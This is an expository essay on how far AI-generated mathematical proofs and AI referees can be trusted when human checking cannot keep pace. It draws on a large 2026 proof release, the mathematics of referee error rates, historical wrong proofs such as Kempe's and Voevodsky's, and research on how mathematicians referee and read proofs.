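# Trusting AI referees where human verifiers cannot keep up

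## What a referee does, and why checking has fallen behind

A mathematical proof derives a statement from axioms, and from theorems already derived from them, by steps that allow no exceptions. Weaker evidence does not settle a question, since a pattern that a computer has confirmed for the first trillion whole numbers may still fail at the next one. Because one wrong step can invalidate a long argument, mathematicians read each other's proofs before building on them, and journals have made this reading a regular duty called refereeing. During 2026, AI systems began to write research-level proofs faster than qualified people can read them, and machines now do a growing share of the checking too.

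An editor sends a manuscript to one or two experts in its subject and asks whether the result is new, whether it is worth publishing, and whether the proof is right. Checking the proof takes the most time. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) explains that experts check that new work is correct before it joins the literature, and for some long technical papers this takes years. A favourable report is an expert's opinion that the argument holds, but it does not guarantee every line, because referees differ in how much they recalculate and usually take standard results on trust.

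### Informal and formal proofs

Most of what a referee reads is informal proof, which mixes prose with symbols and relies on a trained reader to fill in what the author leaves out. For example, to prove informally that two odd numbers add up to an even one, an author can write the numbers as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, so that their sum is 2(a + b + 1), which is even. Most readers accept this at once, supplying several facts the proof doesn't mention, such as that every odd number has that form and that the terms of a sum can be reordered. Research papers leave far wider gaps, where "it is easy to see" may stand for a page of work and a citation may stand for a book.

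A formal proof uses an artificial language with fixed rules of logic. Every line must follow from earlier lines by one of those rules, so a program can check the proof without understanding the subject. The software for writing and checking such proofs is called a proof assistant. The main examples are Lean, which OpenAI uses for its mathematical results, and Rocq, formerly called Coq. If the software is sound, a proof that passes contains no invalid steps. But it proves only the formal statement that someone typed in, which may differ from the theorem in the paper.

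A result can have both a written proof and a formal one. For OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a smaller release than the one of October 2026, an internal model found the arguments, people worked with the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean. The manuscript and the Lean code serve different purposes. Quanta Magazine described how colleagues checked a result by the mathematician Levent Alpöge in two ways. Phillip Engel of the University of Illinois in Chicago did the computations himself until he was convinced, and Boris Alexeev of OpenAI formally proved a version of the statement. The mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid cautioned that the formal proof made people confident in the statement, but that they had only begun to understand Alpöge's own argument and how it connects to the formal one.

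An AI referee is an AI system that judges whether technical work is correct. It is usually a language model that reads the prose much as a human referee would. The manuscript does not need to be translated into Lean, so anyone can try an AI referee on any manuscript within minutes, but its verdict is not backed by fixed rules of logic.

AI safety researchers consider machine refereeing a case of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on work that the supervisors cannot fully judge without help. A supervisor might ask a second AI system to look for faults in the first one's work, or require work in a form that a program can check. Mathematics is a good subject for studying these methods because a proof is either right or wrong, regardless of who can tell.

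### The release of October 2026

The shortage of readers was already visible at a small scale in February 2026, when OpenAI ran an internal model on the ten research-level problems in the First Proof challenge. OpenAI conceded in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review. Ten proofs are still few enough for a field's experts to check.

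The load then grew quickly. OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August, and by 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. Its announcement, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, puts the average cost of a result at the computing equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. For 372 results that comes to roughly 1,100 hours, or a month and a half for one session that never stops, and far less for many sessions at once. Some results certainly cost more. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, infer as much for a 199-page paper that excludes zeros of the Riemann zeta function from a region where nobody could rule them out before. (A proof of the full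 Riemann hypothesis followed in November.)

Nobody has published a matching estimate of the time readers would need. As a rough guess, if one expert could check one manuscript in a working week, which is optimistic for 199 pages, the whole collection would take one person about 14 years. Only a few people have the background to check any given paper, and the writing is sometimes hard even for them to follow. A senior mathematician quoted in Information Age tried to read the solution to a favourite problem and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". Understanding the papers also matters for more than certification. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026, *The Mathocalypse*) expects practical uses from these ideas if and when the relevant mathematicians have understood them.

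OpenAI concedes in its repository notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", a line repeated at the top of *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of part of the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that on 7 October the company withdrew one paper because a sign error had invalidated an argument in it, and two more because they depended on a construction that the same error had invalidated. A sign error is a plus where a minus belongs, or the reverse. If an argument needs a quantity that is never negative, x² + y² works, but if the correct expression is x² − y², the conclusion does not follow, and neither does anything that rests on it. By 10 October Leech and colleagues had counted another 14 proofs in need of repair, a number they consider normal for mathematics at the frontier.

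How much of the release had formal backing depends on what one counts. The figure of 722 counts manuscripts, while 372 counts problems, or more exactly groups of related results. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) calls them "groups", and *OpenAI Math Collection* calls them "families". In theoretical computer science, 40 families contain 73 manuscripts. One family concerns the Unique Games Conjecture, a central conjecture about which problems are hard for computers to solve even approximately, and includes the main proof and separate papers on related problems. Aaronson writes of "372 of these papers", which uses the number of problems as a number of manuscripts.

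Leech and colleagues count by problem. They report that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems (about 234) and special cases for another 27% (about 100). A complete Lean certificate accompanied 42%, or about 156 on the same base. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard counts by manuscript. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, his blog about Lean, he wrote that around 45% of the 722 manuscripts, or about 325, had some Lean code. He also mentioned 290 theorems with Lean code but did not reconcile the two figures. Having some Lean code is a weaker condition than having a complete certificate, and for a few dozen of those theorems the code does not even state the paper's main result.

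By Buzzard's figure, about 400 manuscripts, including the three withdrawn ones, relied on informal proof alone. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 are roughly 9% of them. Choosing which attempts to publish already involved judging whether they were correct, before any outside reader saw them.

### What an acceptance is worth

A referee, human or machine, can go wrong in two ways. The miss rate is the share of wrong arguments that the referee accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct arguments that the referee rejects. To work out how likely accepted work is to be wrong, a reader needs both rates and the share of wrong arguments among everything submitted.

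Let e be the share of submissions that are wrong, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate. Out of all submissions, a share em is wrong and gets through. A share 1 − e is correct, and of these the referee lets through 1 − f, so a share (1 − e)(1 − f) is correct and gets through. The chance that an accepted submission is wrong is the first share divided by the sum of both:

em / (em + (1 − e)(1 − f))

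Suppose a referee misses 30% of wrong arguments (m = 0.3) and raises a false alarm on 10% of correct ones (f = 0.1). If 200 of 1,000 manuscripts are wrong (e = 0.2), the referee accepts 60 wrong ones and 720 correct ones, so about 7.7% of the accepted manuscripts are wrong. If only 20 of the 1,000 are wrong (e = 0.02), the same referee accepts 6 wrong ones and 882 correct ones, so about 0.7% of the accepted manuscripts are wrong. An acceptance is therefore more than ten times as likely to be a mistake in the first case as in the second.

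The reason is clearer in odds. Before the check, the odds that a manuscript is wrong are e to 1 − e. Acceptance multiplies those odds by m / (1 − f), which for this referee is 0.3 / 0.9, or one third. Odds of 1 to 4 become 1 to 12, and odds of 1 to 49 become 1 to 147. A check of this quality improves any pool of manuscripts, but a bad pool stays fairly bad. If half of all submissions were wrong, a quarter of the accepted ones would be too.

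Rejections need the same care. In the pile with 200 wrong manuscripts, the referee rejects 140 wrong ones and 80 correct ones, so a rejection is more likely right than not. In the pile with 20 wrong manuscripts, it rejects 14 wrong ones and 98 correct ones, so seven in eight rejections are mistaken. The same problem arises in an experiment that Information Age describes, in which the article's author asked GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models, about the October results. The model rejected at least one of the best-known results as "a serious hallucination". That verdict is very hard to use without some idea of how often the model rejects correct proofs and how many proofs in the release were wrong.

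Nobody knows e for the October release. Three withdrawals out of 722 manuscripts make 0.4%, and including the 14 repairs raises the figure to about 2.4%, but this counts only errors found in the first few days, when most of the collection had hardly been read. The formula also treats each manuscript separately, although the manuscripts depend on one another. The release's 62-page proof about Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers (whether an algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions) depends, as Leech and colleagues point out, on two other new results from the same release, neither of them confirmed at the time. If each of three such papers had an independent 7.7% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one was wrong would be about 21%.

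Finally, the miss rate depends on both the referee and the kind of work it checks. A rate measured on human authors' mistakes may not hold for a model's, which can occur in different places and read more smoothly. A person who depends on the referee can hardly learn its miss rate from experience, because an accepted error looks the same as an accepted truth until someone finds the flaw. Even a careless referee can keep a clean record as long as nobody else checks. Confidence in a referee therefore has to come from something other than its past acceptances. What must be true of a check for a person who cannot redo it to rely on it?

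## Accepted proofs that were wrong for years

Mathematicians have traditionally trusted a proof because experts have read it and found nothing wrong. In *Proofs for a Price*, the philosopher De Toffoli (2024) cautions that a proof's correctness is not obvious on its face, and that the people who check proofs are fallible and sometimes too tired or too busy to check at all. In several well-documented cases, mistakes took years to come to light. In one of them, an author went on believing a false theorem for fifteen years after another mathematician had posted a counterexample.

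### Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie conjectured that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two countries with a common border have the same colour. Arthur Cayley revived the question at a London Mathematical Society meeting in June 1878. A year later Alfred Kempe, a London barrister and former student of Cayley's, announced a proof in *Nature*, and the *American Journal of Mathematics* printed it in full soon afterwards. The proof stood unchallenged for eleven years, and Kempe became a fellow of the Royal Society (Rutherford, 2026, *The Four Colour Theorem at Fifty*).

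Every map contains a country with at most five neighbours. Kempe's proof removes such a country, colours the smaller map with four colours, and then puts the country back. If its neighbours use only three colours, the country can take the fourth. If they use all four, some of the map needs recolouring, and Kempe invented a tool for this that mathematicians still use.

Starting from a green country, for example, one can collect every green or yellow country that can be reached from it by passing only through green and yellow ones. Swapping green and yellow throughout this region turns the starting country yellow and keeps the map properly coloured, because any country that touches the region from outside is red or blue.

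The proof is correct when the missing country has four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in that order around it. If the red and green neighbours lie in different red–green regions, swapping the two colours throughout the red neighbour's region turns that neighbour green and frees red for the missing country. If they lie in the same region, that region and the missing country form a ring that separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one. Swapping blue and yellow throughout the blue neighbour's blue–yellow region then leaves the yellow neighbour unchanged and frees blue.

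With five neighbours and four colours, one colour appears twice. Suppose two neighbours are green, the red one sits between them, and no single exchange frees a colour. Kempe then made two exchanges, turning one green neighbour yellow and the other blue, so that green would be free for the missing country. He had a good argument that each exchange was safe on its own, but he didn't show that it was safe to make both.

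A map of nine countries is enough to show the fault. MathWorld's *Fritsch Graph* describes one of the two smallest such maps as a network, with dots for countries and lines for shared borders. In the version below, country U is the missing one.

| Country | Borders on | Colour at the start | After the exchange at F alone | After the exchange at H alone | After both at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
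| U | A, B, C, F, H | none | none | none | none |
| A | U, B, D, F, G | blue | blue | blue | blue |
| B | U, A, E, G, H | yellow | yellow | yellow | yellow |
| C | U, D, E, F, H | red | red | red | red |
| D | A, C, E, F, G | yellow | **green** | yellow | **green** |
| E | B, C, D, G, H | blue | blue | **green** | **green** |
| F | U, A, C, D | green | **yellow** | green | **yellow** |
| G | A, B, D, E | red | red | red | red |
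| H | U, B, C, E | green | green | **blue** | **blue** |

The neighbours of U are A (blue), B (yellow), C (red), and F and H (both green). Kempe would turn F yellow and H blue. The countries C, E, G and A form a red–blue chain, which with U makes a ring that separates F from B, so a green–yellow exchange at F cannot turn B green. Similarly, C, D, G and B form a red–yellow chain, which with U separates H from A, so a green–blue exchange at H cannot turn A green. The two exchanges look independent, and the table shows that either one alone leaves a proper colouring.

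Making both exchanges at once turns D and E green, but D borders E. Making them one after the other also fails. Once D is green, the red–yellow chain is broken at D, and the green–blue region that starts at H now runs through E and D to A. Exchanging the colours in that region turns A green, and U again has neighbours in all four colours. Starting with the exchange at H fails in the same way. The two rings cross, so an exchange that leaves one intact can break the other.

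The map can still be four-coloured, with F, G and H green, U and E red, A and C blue, and B and D yellow. Kempe's method misses this colouring because it uses a fixed procedure to repair an existing one, and that procedure fails on the starting colouring here.

*How false is Kempe's proof of the Four Color Theorem?* (Gethner, Kallichanda and colleagues, 2009) reports that Kempe's method always succeeds on maps of eight or fewer countries, so a reader in 1879 who tested it on maps that small would have found nothing wrong. On larger maps, the outcome depends on the order in which the countries are removed and returned. Five groups programmed the method separately and ran it on a nine-country map in all 362,880 possible orders. Four groups recorded failures in about 14% of the orders and the fifth in under 4%. The paper attributes this gap to differences in the programs or in how the groups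 calculated the rates. On a larger map due to Charles de la Vallée Poussin, every group's failure rate was below 1%. Mathematicians had singled out these maps because the method can fail on them, so someone trying maps at random would presumably have met failures even less often.

The way Kempe wrote the paper also made the error harder to find. Sipka, in *Alfred Bray Kempe's "Proof" of the Four-Color Theorem*, observes that Kempe's 16 diagrams are simple and mostly illustrate definitions, and that none shows the argument applied to a map of any complexity. The rest of the paper is almost entirely prose, well written but hard to verify.

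Percy Heawood found the flaw in 1890 by constructing a map on which the two exchanges interfere with each other. De la Vallée Poussin found it independently in 1896, so news of the correction evidently travelled slowly. Neither Kempe nor any contemporary could repair the proof. Heawood did show that Kempe's method proves a weaker theorem, that five colours are always enough, since five neighbours can then all have different colours and the exchanges no longer interfere.

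The four-colour theorem turned out to be true. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof that used Kempe's chains and about 1,200 hours of computing, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier formalised a later version in Coq. Some philosophers doubted whether an argument that nobody could read in full was a proof. Rutherford recounts that defenders replied that the parts of the 1976 proof checked by hand had contained more errors than the parts checked by machine, and that all the errors in the hand-checked parts could be repaired.

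### The errors that alarmed Voevodsky

Kempe worked before modern refereeing and outside the universities, but leading specialists also made errors in the 1980s and 1990s. The mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky described a series of these, including two of his own, in *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations*, a 2014 essay in the newsletter of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where he was a professor.

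Most of them are in motivic cohomology, a theory that attaches algebraic quantities to shapes defined by polynomial equations. The theory was still largely conjecture in the 1980s, and Spencer Bloch's 1986 paper *Algebraic Cycles and Higher K-theory* was a groundbreaking attempt to give it a foundation. Soon after publication, Andrei Suslin found a mistake in the proof of the paper's Lemma 1.1, a result for moving pieces of a shape into a convenient position. Nobody could fix that proof, which left almost all of the paper's claims unsupported. A new proof became public only in 1993. It replaced one paragraph of the original with thirty pages of complex argument, and specialists took many more years to accept it.

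The new proof relied on an older result by Mark Spivakovsky, who at about the same time announced a proof of a much larger conjecture, resolution of singularities. Roughly, the conjecture is that the sharp points and self-crossings of such shapes can always be smoothed out in a controlled way. Specialists believed Spivakovsky's proof for several years before somebody found a mistake. In 2014 Voevodsky described the conjecture as still open.

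Voevodsky, Suslin and Eric Friedlander had meanwhile developed an approach to motivic cohomology that avoided Bloch's lemma. It depended on *Cohomological Theory of Presheaves with Transfers*, a paper Voevodsky had written in 1992–93. From 1993, several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used it in their work. In 1999–2000 Voevodsky lectured on it in Princeton, and Pierre Deligne, a colleague at the Institute, took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that his proof of a key lemma was wrong and that the lemma could not be proved as stated.

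Luckily, he could prove a weaker and more complicated lemma that was enough for every application. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Publications*, an annotated list of his work, the bad lemma was in both the early preprint and the version published in a Princeton University Press book in 2000. The corrected argument did not appear until 2006.

Voevodsky wrote of this episode, "This story got me scared." The specialists who missed the mistake had worked through the paper in seminars. He did not think their oversight was an accident, because a hard technical argument from a trusted author "is hardly ever checked in detail" if it resembles arguments already known to be correct.

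His other error was more serious, since it concerned a theorem that is false. In the late 1970s Alexander Grothendieck had proposed a link between two kinds of mathematical object. A homotopy type is, roughly, what remains of a shape when stretching and bending make no difference. An infinity-groupoid is an algebraic record of points, of paths between points, of deformations between paths, of deformations between those, and so on without end. Mikhail Kapranov and Voevodsky announced in 1990 that they could make this link precise, and published the full argument in 1991. (Voevodsky's essay gives the year as 1989.)

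In October 1998 Carlos Simpson posted a preprint about groupoids with only three layers. Its argument implied that Kapranov and Voevodsky's main theorem was false. They had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply. Voevodsky remained sure of the theorem until autumn 2013.

He blamed two things for the delay. Simpson had a counterexample but could not say where the published proof went wrong, so the mistake might have been in either paper. And by 1998 both Kapranov and Voevodsky had strong reputations. Other researchers doubted the theorem enough to stop using it, but none of them pressed Kapranov and Voevodsky about it. The location of the mistake is still not quite settled. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's list, it is "probably" in the proof of Lemma 3.4, and Simon Henry has carried the general approach through in a later paper.

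When Voevodsky found the mistake in his lemma, he was already working on even more complex structures. He asked himself who would catch his errors there if errors in much simpler arguments took years to find. He largely gave up that line of research and began looking for ways to verify his work by computer.

### An ordinary paper

Most wrong proofs have nothing to do with famous conjectures. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) gives an example from an article he and his former student Ramón Ruiz-Medina published in *Semigroup Forum* in 2023. The proof of Theorem 17 describes certain functions incorrectly, which Ruiz-Medina noticed in 2026. A few months later, Castillo-Ramirez, who had long wondered about the calculation, gave the paper to ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, which identified the same mistake. The theorem still seems to hold with the correct description.

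The dates and outcomes of all six cases are easier to compare side by side.

| Result | Appeared | Fault found | How it came to light | What became of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kempe: four colours suffice | 1879 | 1890 | Heawood built a map that defeats the method | True; a new proof followed in 1976 |
| Bloch: a lemma on moving cycles | 1986 | Soon after publication | Suslin found the mistake in the proof | Survived; a new proof became public in 1993 |
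| Spivakovsky: resolution of singularities | About the time of Bloch's new proof | Several years later | A mistake in the proof | Unsettled; still open in 2014 |
| Voevodsky: key lemma on presheaves with transfers | 1993 | 1999–2000 | Deligne checked each step of the lectures | Lost as stated; a weaker lemma serves every application |
| Kapranov and Voevodsky: infinity-groupoids and homotopy types | 1990–91 | 1998; Voevodsky agreed in 2013 | Simpson argued that the conclusion could not hold | False |
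| Castillo-Ramirez and Ruiz-Medina: Theorem 17 | 2023 | 2026 | A co-author, then an AI system, noticed it | Seems to hold |

### False theorems and broken proofs

The errors in these cases differ in kind, though people call them all wrong results. Kempe's theorem is true and only his published proof failed, whereas the theorem of Kapranov and Voevodsky is false. Voevodsky's lemma falls somewhere in between, because mathematicians had to abandon the statement but could keep everything he and others had built on it.

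Whether a theorem is false or only its proof is broken matters most to the people who cite it. Quanta Magazine (2015) reports Voevodsky's fear that mistakes would accumulate as mathematics grows, since a flaw in one proof passes to every proof that relies on it. If the cited theorem is false, the later results may be false too, however careful the later work is. If the theorem is true and only its proof is broken, the later results are still true, although for a time nobody has a complete justification for them. For example, anyone who used the four-colour theorem in 1885 reached true conclusions, but the theorem had no valid proof at the time.

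Both kinds are failures for a referee, who has to decide whether the argument proves the statement, and Kempe's did not. But they need different tests. One can refute a false theorem by finding a counterexample, as Simpson did. The four-colour theorem is true and has no counterexample, so Heawood had to find a map on which Kempe's colouring method fails. A referee who mainly asks whether the conclusion is believable, or tests it on examples, would have passed Kempe's paper.

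### Why the faults lasted

The cause Voevodsky stressed is trust in authors, which mathematical training encourages. Kevin Buzzard, in *Proving theorems with computers* (2020), explains that doctoral students may assume any result that has appeared in a reasonably prestigious journal, provided their adviser believes it. His own thesis depended throughout on a theorem of Deligne's whose proof he had not read in detail. The literature then contained only a sketch of the proof, but it was "known to the experts". The practice is sensible, since nobody could do research if they first had to check everything back to the axioms. But very few people may have read the proof of a theorem that has been cited a hundred times.

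Reputation cannot explain everything, however. Kempe was a barrister, though a well-connected one, and his proof lasted longer than Voevodsky's lemma did. His argument was easy to follow, which may have made readers less inclined to test it. Bloch's paragraph and Voevodsky's lemma, by contrast, took far more work to check than to read. When a paragraph takes thirty pages to write out in full, a referee who spends an hour on it has hardly begun. Deligne found the mistake by going through every step, apparently without relying on any fact that the seminar groups lacked.

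Later work also won't run into trouble if a flawed proof has a true or nearly true conclusion. Mathematicians normally use only a theorem's statement, so if the statement is correct, nothing they derive from it will contradict anything else, however bad the original proof. This is why years of successful use did so little to expose Voevodsky's lemma, whose weaker replacement supports all the same applications. A false theorem is more likely to be found out, but only while people are using it. Once doubts about the infinity-groupoid theorem had led others to avoid it, they had less reason to find out exactly what was wrong.

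Some objections are also easier to settle than others. Castillo-Ramirez points out that if someone tells him a lemma fails for n = 2 and shows him why, he can confirm it in a few minutes, whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. Heawood's objection was quick to check because anyone could colour his map and watch the method fail. Simpson's counterexample used advanced mathematics, so accepting it meant trusting one difficult argument over another. He had not identified a faulty line in the proof, so the authors could go on believing it, and one of them did so for fifteen years.

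### What the record leaves out

These cases show that experts can accept a wrong proof for years. They do not show how often this happens, because they include only known misses, the errors that somebody later found. No one knows how many wrong proofs the same experts rejected, or how many they accepted that are still undetected.

The sample is also skewed toward proofs of famous conjectures, which have many readers and give someone a strong incentive to refute them. An error in a paper that nobody uses can go unnoticed indefinitely. Castillo-Ramirez says that journals rarely print corrections, and that specialists share many known mistakes only in conversation. Over several months, he had AI check a few dozen published papers in areas that interest him. It flagged mistakes in five, all of them real, but he does not know what it missed in the others.

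Buzzard, a leading advocate of proof assistants, takes a more reassuring view. In *What is the point of computers?* (2022), he accepts that small errors in human proofs are common but judges the mathematical community well equipped to find and fix them. The cases partly support him. Bloch's and Voevodsky's theories both survived, and Kempe's failed proof supplied ideas for the successful one. But repairable errors may also be more likely to become known, since authors have much more reason to announce a repair than to announce that a paper is worthless.

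Delays in discovery also distort the record, because an error from the 1990s that takes forty years to find cannot yet appear in any list of mistakes. Suppose readers have found four serious errors in a group of papers published ten years ago, and every error has the same chance of discovery each year. If that chance is 5%, ten years expose 1 − 0.95¹⁰ of the errors, or about 40%, and the papers probably contained around 10. If it is 1%, ten years expose only about 10%, and the same four known errors mean the papers probably contained around 42.

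## Whether proofs are believed because a community tests them

Experts missed errors in proofs by Kempe and Voevodsky for years, yet mathematics has held up well overall. One explanation is that mathematicians come to believe a theorem slowly, as many people retell its proof, find other proofs and build on the result. The computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis gave the best-known version of this explanation in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979).

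Supporters of program verification, the attempt to prove by formal logic that a computer program meets its specification, wanted programs to become as certain as theorems. De Millo and colleagues replied that these supporters had misunderstood how theorems become certain, and that a proof too long and dull to read would convince nobody. If they were right, a Lean certificate for a proof that nobody has read is worth very little.

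### The argument of 1979

The main argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because a community reads its proof, retells it, uses the result and generalises it.
2. Formal verifications are so long and tedious that no community will do any of this with them.
3. A formal verification therefore cannot earn the kind of belief that a theorem earns.

In support of the first premise, De Millo and colleagues describe how a proof comes to be believed. It starts as a message that a mathematician tries out on colleagues at a blackboard. If they find it believable, the mathematician writes it up, circulates a draft and submits it to a journal, where referees screen it. Readers who accept the published proof restate it in their own terms, and some find new proofs. Gauss alone found at least half a dozen proofs of the law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem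 about remainders of square numbers, and by 1979 mathematicians knew more than fifty. Engineers may put numbers into the result and build bridges that stand. Other fields may adopt the method, as happened with forcing, which Paul Cohen used in set theory in 1964. Hardly anyone understood forcing at first, but after others recast it in algebraic terms, it became routine material for graduate students.

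Most theorems are never tested by the community. The paper cites Stanislaw Ulam's estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year, and most of them attract no attention.

For the second premise, the paper describes a hypothetical programmer who feeds a 300-line program into an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of verification. Nobody would read them, sketch them on a napkin or borrow an idea from them, so people would have to believe the verification blindly or not at all. Programs also change constantly, and according to the paper, there is no reason to expect a verification to carry over to a version that differs by a single line.

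Three further objections do not depend on anyone's reading habits. First, people start with an informal idea of what a program should do, so the step from that idea to a formal specification is informal. Second, a verification is useful only if the program and the specification have independent origins, and in practice programmers adjust each to fit the other. Third, people who believe that a system cannot fail remove its safeguards, which makes the eventual failure worse. The paper calls this the Titanic effect.

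### How well use tests a proof

Other mathematicians found Kempe's and Bloch's mistakes without relying on formal logic, which supports part of the first premise. But years of use did not expose the mistake in Voevodsky's lemma, so use is a weaker test of a proof than the premise implies.

De Millo and colleagues describe an American and a Japanese group of topologists who announced contradictory results about the same object. Each group had every reason to find a fault in the other's proof, but neither found one. A third group then produced another proof that agreed with the American result, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider. The balance of evidence had shifted toward the American result, but the matter was not settled, because nobody had yet found a wrong line in either proof. Agreement between two proofs is strong evidence if the groups would tend to make different mistakes,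 but much weaker if both relied on the same bad lemma or method of calculation.

A whole community can also be wrong. In *Theoretical mathematics*, a 1993 article, the mathematical physicist Jaffe and the topologist Quinn warned against accepting intuitive arguments in place of proofs. One of their examples is the Italian school of algebraic geometry, which collapsed after a generation of brilliant speculation and left work that took a long time to repair. Its members discussed, used and extended each other's results, which is the social process that the 1979 paper describes, but their standard of proof was not strict enough. Jaffe and Quinn also cite Poincaré's *Analysis Situs* of 1895, which founded algebraic topology but left so many claims unproved that the subject took fifteen or twenty years to really develop.

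Jaffe and Quinn compare proof to experiment in the natural sciences. A proof makes a claim reliable, and finding it often turns up new facts and ideas. They accepted speculation but wanted authors to label it, and they wanted much of the credit to go to whoever eventually supplies the proof.

The topologist William Thurston, whose work they had used as an example, replied in 1994 with *On proof and progress in mathematics*. He argued that the product of mathematics is human understanding, and that theorems matter as a means to it. He compared people who want only theorems to beginners with a computer who print the first 10,000 primes and then find they have no use for the list. He saw the dispute over the computer proof of the four-colour theorem in the same way. He thought that few people doubted the result, but that many still wanted to understand why it was true.

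Thurston also described how two specialists in the same field can often explain a new proof to each other in minutes, while the written version takes up 15 or 20 pages and needs hours or days of reading. When he read a paper in a field he knew, he looked for the idea between the lines and regarded much of the formal text as redundant once he had it. This is an efficient way to learn mathematics, but it is very close to passing over what looks familiar, the habit that Voevodsky blamed for his undetected error.

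Both sides had something at stake. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people often quote Thurston's essay without mentioning that he was defending his own work on geometrization. This is a far-reaching theorem about three-dimensional spaces, and he never published his proof in full. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn praised his reply but doubted that others could rely on informal understanding as safely as a mathematician of his extraordinary ability. The disagreement is partly about which readers one has in mind. A specialist who can rebuild a missing argument loses little if given only a sketch, but someone in a neighbouring field who only wants to cite the theorem needs to know that it is true.

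### What referees and readers do

Philosophers and sociologists only recently began to collect systematic evidence on mathematical refereeing. For *Peer Review and Knowledge by Testimony in Mathematics*, Christian Geist, Benedikt Löwe and Bart Van Kerkhove (2010) asked journal editors what they expect from referees. The answers did not support the idea that referees always check every proof in detail. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, by Christian Greiffenhagen (2023), draws on 95 interviews with editors and more than 100 referee reports and other documents. The editors knew that refereeing does not guarantee correctness, but still thought it added some certainty. Referees and authors sometimes disagreed about whether an argument was a proof, usually because they disagreed about how large a gap an author may leave.

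Mathematical proofs normally contain gaps. In *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs* (2020), Line Edslev Andersen used interviews with mathematicians about their refereeing to study the steps that authors leave out on purpose. She found that refereeing limits some kinds of gap but does not remove them all. The missing steps in a published proof are therefore ones that a specialist considers easy to supply, and the specialist can be wrong.

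After publication, readers check even less. Juan Pablo Mejia-Ramos and Keith Weber surveyed 118 mathematicians in leading American departments for *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (2014). The respondents said they commonly read published proofs to gain insight, not to check them, and considered the reputation of the author and the journal. They described refereeing as a substantially different activity. This is a problem for the first premise of the 1979 argument, which counts every later reader as another test, because many of those readers assume somebody else has done the testing.

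Weber (2008), in *How mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof*, observed eight mathematicians as they judged whether short arguments were valid proofs. To check a step, they sometimes constructed a rigorous subproof, sometimes reasoned informally, and sometimes tried examples. Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock (2012), in *Expert and novice approaches to reading mathematical proofs*, recorded the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 undergraduates. The mathematicians' eyes moved back and forth between consecutive lines more than the undergraduates' did, apparently looking for the unstated reason that links one line to the next. Even so, the mathematicians did not always agree on whether a short proof was valid.

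A larger study confirmed the disagreement. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos, Weber and Alcock (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, gave 109 research mathematicians an argument from undergraduate calculus that derives the integral of 1/x by taking the rule for other powers of x and letting the power approach −1. The conclusion is a standard fact, but the argument may be at fault because it exchanges a limit and an integral without showing that the exchange is allowed. Some participants accepted the argument as a proof and others rejected it, with applied mathematicians accepting it more often than pure mathematicians. Most of those who accepted it did not change their minds when they were shown the objection.

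So they thought a proof of this kind could leave the gap open, and had not simply overlooked it. For an argument like this one, a referee's miss rate depends on whose standard defines an error, whereas a proof assistant applies one standard to everybody. These experiments used short arguments and readers who had no stake in the result, so they are weak evidence of how often a referee with three months and a 60-page paper overlooks a real mistake, which nobody seems to have measured.

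Line Edslev Andersen, Hanne Andersen and Henrik Kragh Sørensen observe in *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2021) that many mathematicians want several experts to have checked a result before they rely on it in their own proofs. This makes sense because experts with different backgrounds check in different ways, so each may catch what the others miss. If three referees each miss 30% of wrong proofs and their misses are independent, all three will miss 2.7% of them (0.3³), but the figure stays near 30% if they all skip the same "standard" step.

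### Length, and whether anyone has to read

The second premise was partly right. Formal proofs are long, and hardly anyone reads them from start to finish. The 1963 proof of the odd-order theorem, a central result about finite symmetry groups, is 255 pages long. Bernstein (2025) recounts in *Papers with computer-checked proofs* that fifteen people later wrote a formal version of more than 150,000 lines, about 3,000 pages at 50 lines to the page.

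Such proofs might still earn comparable belief, however. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, also published in 1979, that a traditional proof is convincing, can in principle be formalised, and can be surveyed, meaning that a person can read and check all of it. Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem was convincing, but nobody could survey the computer's part. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who accepts the theorem on this basis relies partly on an experiment, and that mathematicians had therefore changed what they mean by a proof.

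Tymoczko imagined a community of Martian mathematicians with a genius called Simon. Simon first proves many theorems in the ordinary way. Later he announces results whose proofs are too long to write out and assures everyone that he has verified them, and the Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer has the same logical form as an appeal to Simon, but is more respectable because there is evidence from experience and engineering that computers are reliable.

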